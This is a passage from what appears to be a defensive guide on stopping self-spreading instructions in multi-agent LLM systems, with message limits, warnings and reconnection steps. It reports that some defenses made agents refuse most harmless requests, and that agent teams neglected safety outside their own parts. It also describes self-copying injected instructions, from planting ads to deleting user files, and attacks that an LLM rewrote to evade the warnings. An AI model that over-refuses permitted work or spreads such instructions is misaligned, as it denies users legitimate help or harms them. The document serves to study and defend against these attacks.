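The defenses also reduced the number of messages from compromised agents, by up to 2.8 with GPT-4 Turbo and passive instructions. Active vaccines had the best average result, but their lead over the two kinds of instructions could be chance. The defenses differed much more in their effect on cooperation. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instructions prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% with passive instructions and 17% with active ones. Passive vaccines also prevented every explosion with that model, and acceptance stayed at 92%.

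Some defenses failed on individual models, which the averages don't show. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, explosions were more common with either kind of instructions or with active vaccines than with no defense. With GPT-4o mini, passive vaccines made no difference, while active ones raised the share of safe runs from 50% to 86%. An operator would have to test a defense on each model in the fleet.

The cooperation test is also narrow. All six harmless requests concerned toxic substances or radiation, so an agent that refused them might still have cooperated normally on everyday work. Peigné and colleagues acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

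All four defenses act on the recipient, but the active ones also need a working channel because agents have to warn one another. A strict message cap could delay those warnings, so agents should report suspicions to a monitored address that is exempt from the cap. The operator can then verify a warning and send it to all the agents.

### A one-paragraph warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues got a stronger result from one paragraph in an agent's instructions. It explained that some agents carry ideas that try to spread. If another agent asked it to do something and pass the request on, the agent was told to refuse and help stop the spread.

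The researchers tested the warning in chains of agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages and then kept only their files, with no memory of the conversation. They planted four self-copying instructions, which ranged from saving a cryptocurrency advertisement to deleting a user's files. Without the warning, an agent with such an instruction in its startup file passed it on in 55% of meetings. The warning stopped the spread completely, and some warned agents persuaded the affected agent to remove the instruction from its file.

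The researchers then tried to defeat the warning by having a language model rewrite the attacks over 15 generations. It produced more than 150 versions, and none spread beyond the first agent. Only one version reached the first agent with any regularity, about 5% of the time. The researchers ran this search only against Claude Haiku 4.5 and didn't use known methods for making a model ignore its instructions, so a skilled attacker might do better. Warnings were also much less effective against the attack in *AgentWorm*.

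The warning works by drawing attention to a request to pass something on. A wrong meeting time contains no such request, so the warning would not have helped the workers in the calendar example. It could also make agents refuse legitimate requests to do something and pass the request on, such as when an orchestrator tells a team leader to adopt a new format and brief the rest of the team. An operator should measure how often this happens before relying on the warning.

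### Lower adoption permits looser limits

Papadopoulos and colleagues find that an idea spreads exponentially if each affected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, where *p* is the probability that a meeting passes the idea on. Two meetings are enough at 55%, while at 5% an agent could meet up to 20 others without causing exponential spread.

The earlier formula, R = k·a/r, can express the same result in the form of an hourly limit. If affected agents recover after two hours on average, r is 0.5 per hour. At an adoption rate of 0.25, an operator has to keep exposures below two an hour to hold R below 1. If a warning cuts adoption to 0.05, the operator can allow almost ten exposures an hour, which would interrupt much less legitimate work.

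The warning lowers adoption only for the kinds of bad output it covers. If an operator allows eight exposures an hour and agents still adopt a plausible wrong fact at the old rate of 0.25, R is 4. An operator who loosens the everyday limit should therefore keep a stricter one ready to apply after an alert.

### Channels worth keeping open

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that restricting communication doesn't make a team careful. They asked teams of Claude agents to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The agents couldn't meet both, so they had to choose how much safety to give up.

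Each team had a manager and eight coders, who worked in shared files but couldn't message one another. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by a team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by software that a single agent wrote alone. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1.

The main reason was that nobody took responsibility for the result. Coders finished their own parts but were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and they often ignored problems outside their task. Differences in testing, finding harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams.

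The share of cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points when one coder served as safety lead, with authority to change any file. A safety specification written by the manager and sent to every coder raised it by 15 points, and the two together raised it by 32. A group chat raised it by 12.5 points, but that could have been chance. Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

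The combination was also the most reliable in a second task, building a news recommender, though it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6. Using either the safety lead or the document alone gave uneven results in both tasks. On consulting proposals, an ethics lead from outside the normal chain of command helped teams running on Opus 4.1. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models and didn't test what happens when an operator cuts a team's links.

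Still, the results suggest which links to protect. A safety lead needs access to everyone's work, and the other agents need access to the specification. If segmentation removes that access, each group could go back to checking only its own part. But the group chat result gives little reason to let every agent message every other.

These protected channels could also spread a failure. A safety lead that can change any file is a hub, and a specification written by an affected manager would reach the whole team. An operator can reduce the risk by approving the specification before agents see it and making it read-only. During an outbreak, the lead could keep read access but need approval to change files.

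### Setting limits from logs

An operator needs to know what normal traffic looks like before setting a limit. Sekar, Xie and colleagues, in *A Multi-Resolution Approach for Worm Detection and Containment*, measured this for 1,133 computers in a university department. They used a week of records to count how many different addresses each computer contacted in periods of 20 to 500 seconds. They set limits at the 99.5th percentile, the level that normal traffic exceeds 0.5% of the time.

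Setting separate limits on new contacts over several lengths of time reduces alarms because bursts of new contacts rarely last. A computer might contact many addresses in 20 seconds but not keep that up for eight minutes. A limit over a single short period either misses slow worms or raises constant alarms. With settings that could detect the same range of worms, a single 20-second period produced more than 27,000 alarms a day, while using several periods produced roughly 350.

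In a simulated outbreak of a slow worm, quarantine alone left about 60% of vulnerable machines infected after 1,000 seconds. Adding a limit over one time period reduced that to about 30%, and adding limits over several periods reduced it to 10%.

Agents could have both an hourly and a daily limit on new recipients. If a worker may contact three new recipients in an hour and eight in a day, an affected worker that uses its full hourly limit has to stop contacting new recipients within three hours. Each role needs its own limits.

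The method assumes that most of the logged traffic is legitimate. In the part of OpenAI's package repository that held the second board, most entries seem to have come from agents trying to cheat, so an operator who set a limit from those records would have treated the misuse as normal. Logs from a trial with known tasks are a safer starting point.

### A worked example with 500 agents

Sekar and colleagues choose their alarm thresholds by minimizing the damage done before detection plus the false-alarm rate multiplied by a weight that the administrator picks. Putting both in dollars makes that weight easier to choose. All the numbers in this example are invented. An operator has 500 agents that work around the clock, and the logs show the following:

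| Role | Agents | Median messages an hour | New recipients an hour, 95th percentile | 99th | 99.9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 460 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Reviewer | 30 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Orchestrator | 10 | 60 | 20 | 35 | 60 |

The agents work a total of 12,000 hours a day. If the operator sets every role's limit at its 99th percentile, healthy agents will exceed their limits in about 1% of those hours, causing about 120 false holds a day. Suppose each false hold costs $10 in delay and staff time.

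The damage estimates assume that an outbreak starts with one affected agent, the adoption rate is 0.25, no agent recovers, and the operator stops the outbreak after four hours. An affected agent exposes 12 others an hour without a limit, or as many as a worker is allowed with one. Each affected agent causes $200 of damage. The number affected comes from the earlier formula for I(t), and the last two columns show the damage avoided per day minus the cost of false holds.

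| Limit | False holds a day | Daily cost | Affected per outbreak | Net gain a day, one outbreak every 20 days | Net gain a day, one every 1,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 498 | $0 | $0 |
| 99.9th percentile | 12 | $120 | 224 | $2,620 | −$65 |
| 99th percentile | 120 | $1,200 | 19 | $3,590 | −$1,104 |
| 95th percentile | 600 | $6,000 | 7 | −$1,090 | −$5,902 |

For example, the 99th percentile limit spares 479 agents per outbreak, which saves $95,800. With an outbreak every 20 days, the savings average $4,790 a day, or $3,590 after subtracting the cost of false holds.

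When outbreaks are frequent, a limit at the 99th percentile is best. The strictest limit would spare only 12 more agents per outbreak but cause five times as many false holds. When outbreaks are rare, none of the limits is worthwhile. The loosest one becomes worthwhile at about one outbreak every 15 months, and tightening it to the 99th percentile makes sense only if outbreaks come more often than every 38 days.

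Ellis, Aiken and colleagues (2006) argued in *Graph-based Worm Detection On Operational Enterprise Networks* that routinely shutting down parts of a network on false alarms could do more damage than occasional worms. They tested their detector on about a year of worm-free traffic from a working network, so every alarm was false.

An operator who expects few outbreaks could record violations of the limit and start enforcing it only after an alert. This avoids most of the false holds, but an outbreak would spread freely until the alert came.

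The result depends heavily on the damage per agent. If each affected agent did $20,000 of damage instead of $200, the 99th percentile limit would be the best choice even with one outbreak every 1,000 days. An operator should require approval for actions that could cause harm nobody can price or reverse, instead of relying on an average.

Faster detection and warnings could also reduce the damage without adding false holds. In this model, halving the detection delay helps as much as halving the number of exposures. If a warning cut the adoption rate to 0.05, an outbreak would affect only 11 agents even without a limit. The loosest limit would then cost $120 a day and save only $80 a day, even with an outbreak every 20 days. But if the warning failed in one outbreak out of ten, the limit would save about $346 a day and be worth keeping.

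The example treats every agent as a worker once an outbreak starts, so it underestimates outbreaks that begin with an orchestrator. It also treats every false hold as equally disruptive. Orchestrators account for only 2.4 of the 120 daily holds at the 99th percentile, but holding one could leave dozens of workers waiting.

### Exceptions for urgent and busy agents

A few exceptions can remove many false alarms. Ellis and colleagues reduced theirs from 3.1 to 1.6 a day by exempting three central servers and a security scanner. But a detector that ignores a machine will also miss a worm on it, so an orchestrator should get a higher limit instead of an exemption.

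Urgent work also needs exceptions to the limit, but an agent shouldn't be able to get one by saying that its message is urgent. Most of the malicious instructions in Peigné and colleagues' laboratory included such a claim. The operator can instead approve an exception for a named task and a list of recipients, with an expiry time. If a payment team has to contact 30 suppliers before a deadline, its exception should cover those 30 messages and end at the deadline.

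### Rehearsing a cut

An operator can find out what a cut will disrupt by practicing it. The method Zhou and colleagues used is a good model. Their software intercepts a message after one agent sends it and before another reads it, confirms that the planned fault took effect, and tracks the consequences to the end of the task. For comparison, they also ran tasks through the same software without changing any messages.

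An operator could first rehearse the cut on a copy of one team, with outside actions switched off. After making the cut, the operator repeats Wu and colleagues' marker test to see whether anything still gets through. The operator can use the same rehearsal to send a test correction, measure the five costs, and watch for agents that look for another route.

The rehearsal should also include a cut that closes every path to some piece of evidence. Zhou and colleagues found that agents could recover lost evidence while an unaffected path remained, but not when the same fault had affected every path. If a task can't continue without the evidence, the agent should save its work and wait.

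### The order of reconnection

Once an idea has reached a sizable share of a network, Papadopoulos and colleagues argue, an operator has to reset most of the affected agents at once or it will spread again. Giving the agents immunity, for example with a warning, could avoid this. An operator should therefore clean the whole affected group and add any warning before restoring links between its members. A reasonable order is then:

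1. Corrections from the operator to the agents, and reports from the agents to the operator.
2. The safety lead's access to read everyone's work.
3. Evidence going to reviewers.
4. Links between each orchestrator and its own team, with a strict cap.
5. Links between teams, and finally the normal limits.

The strict cap in step 4 protects the team if the clean-up missed an agent, but it also makes an hour without new cases weak evidence that the clean-up worked. With one exposure an hour and an adoption rate of 0.25, a missed agent causes its first new case after four hours on average. The chance that it causes none in *t* hours is exp(−0.25·*t*), which is 78% after one hour and 5% after 12. The operator would need to wait about 12 hours before moving on, and longer if new cases take time to detect. At six exposures an hour, two hours would give the same confidence, but a missed agent could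 affect many more agents during that time if nobody noticed.
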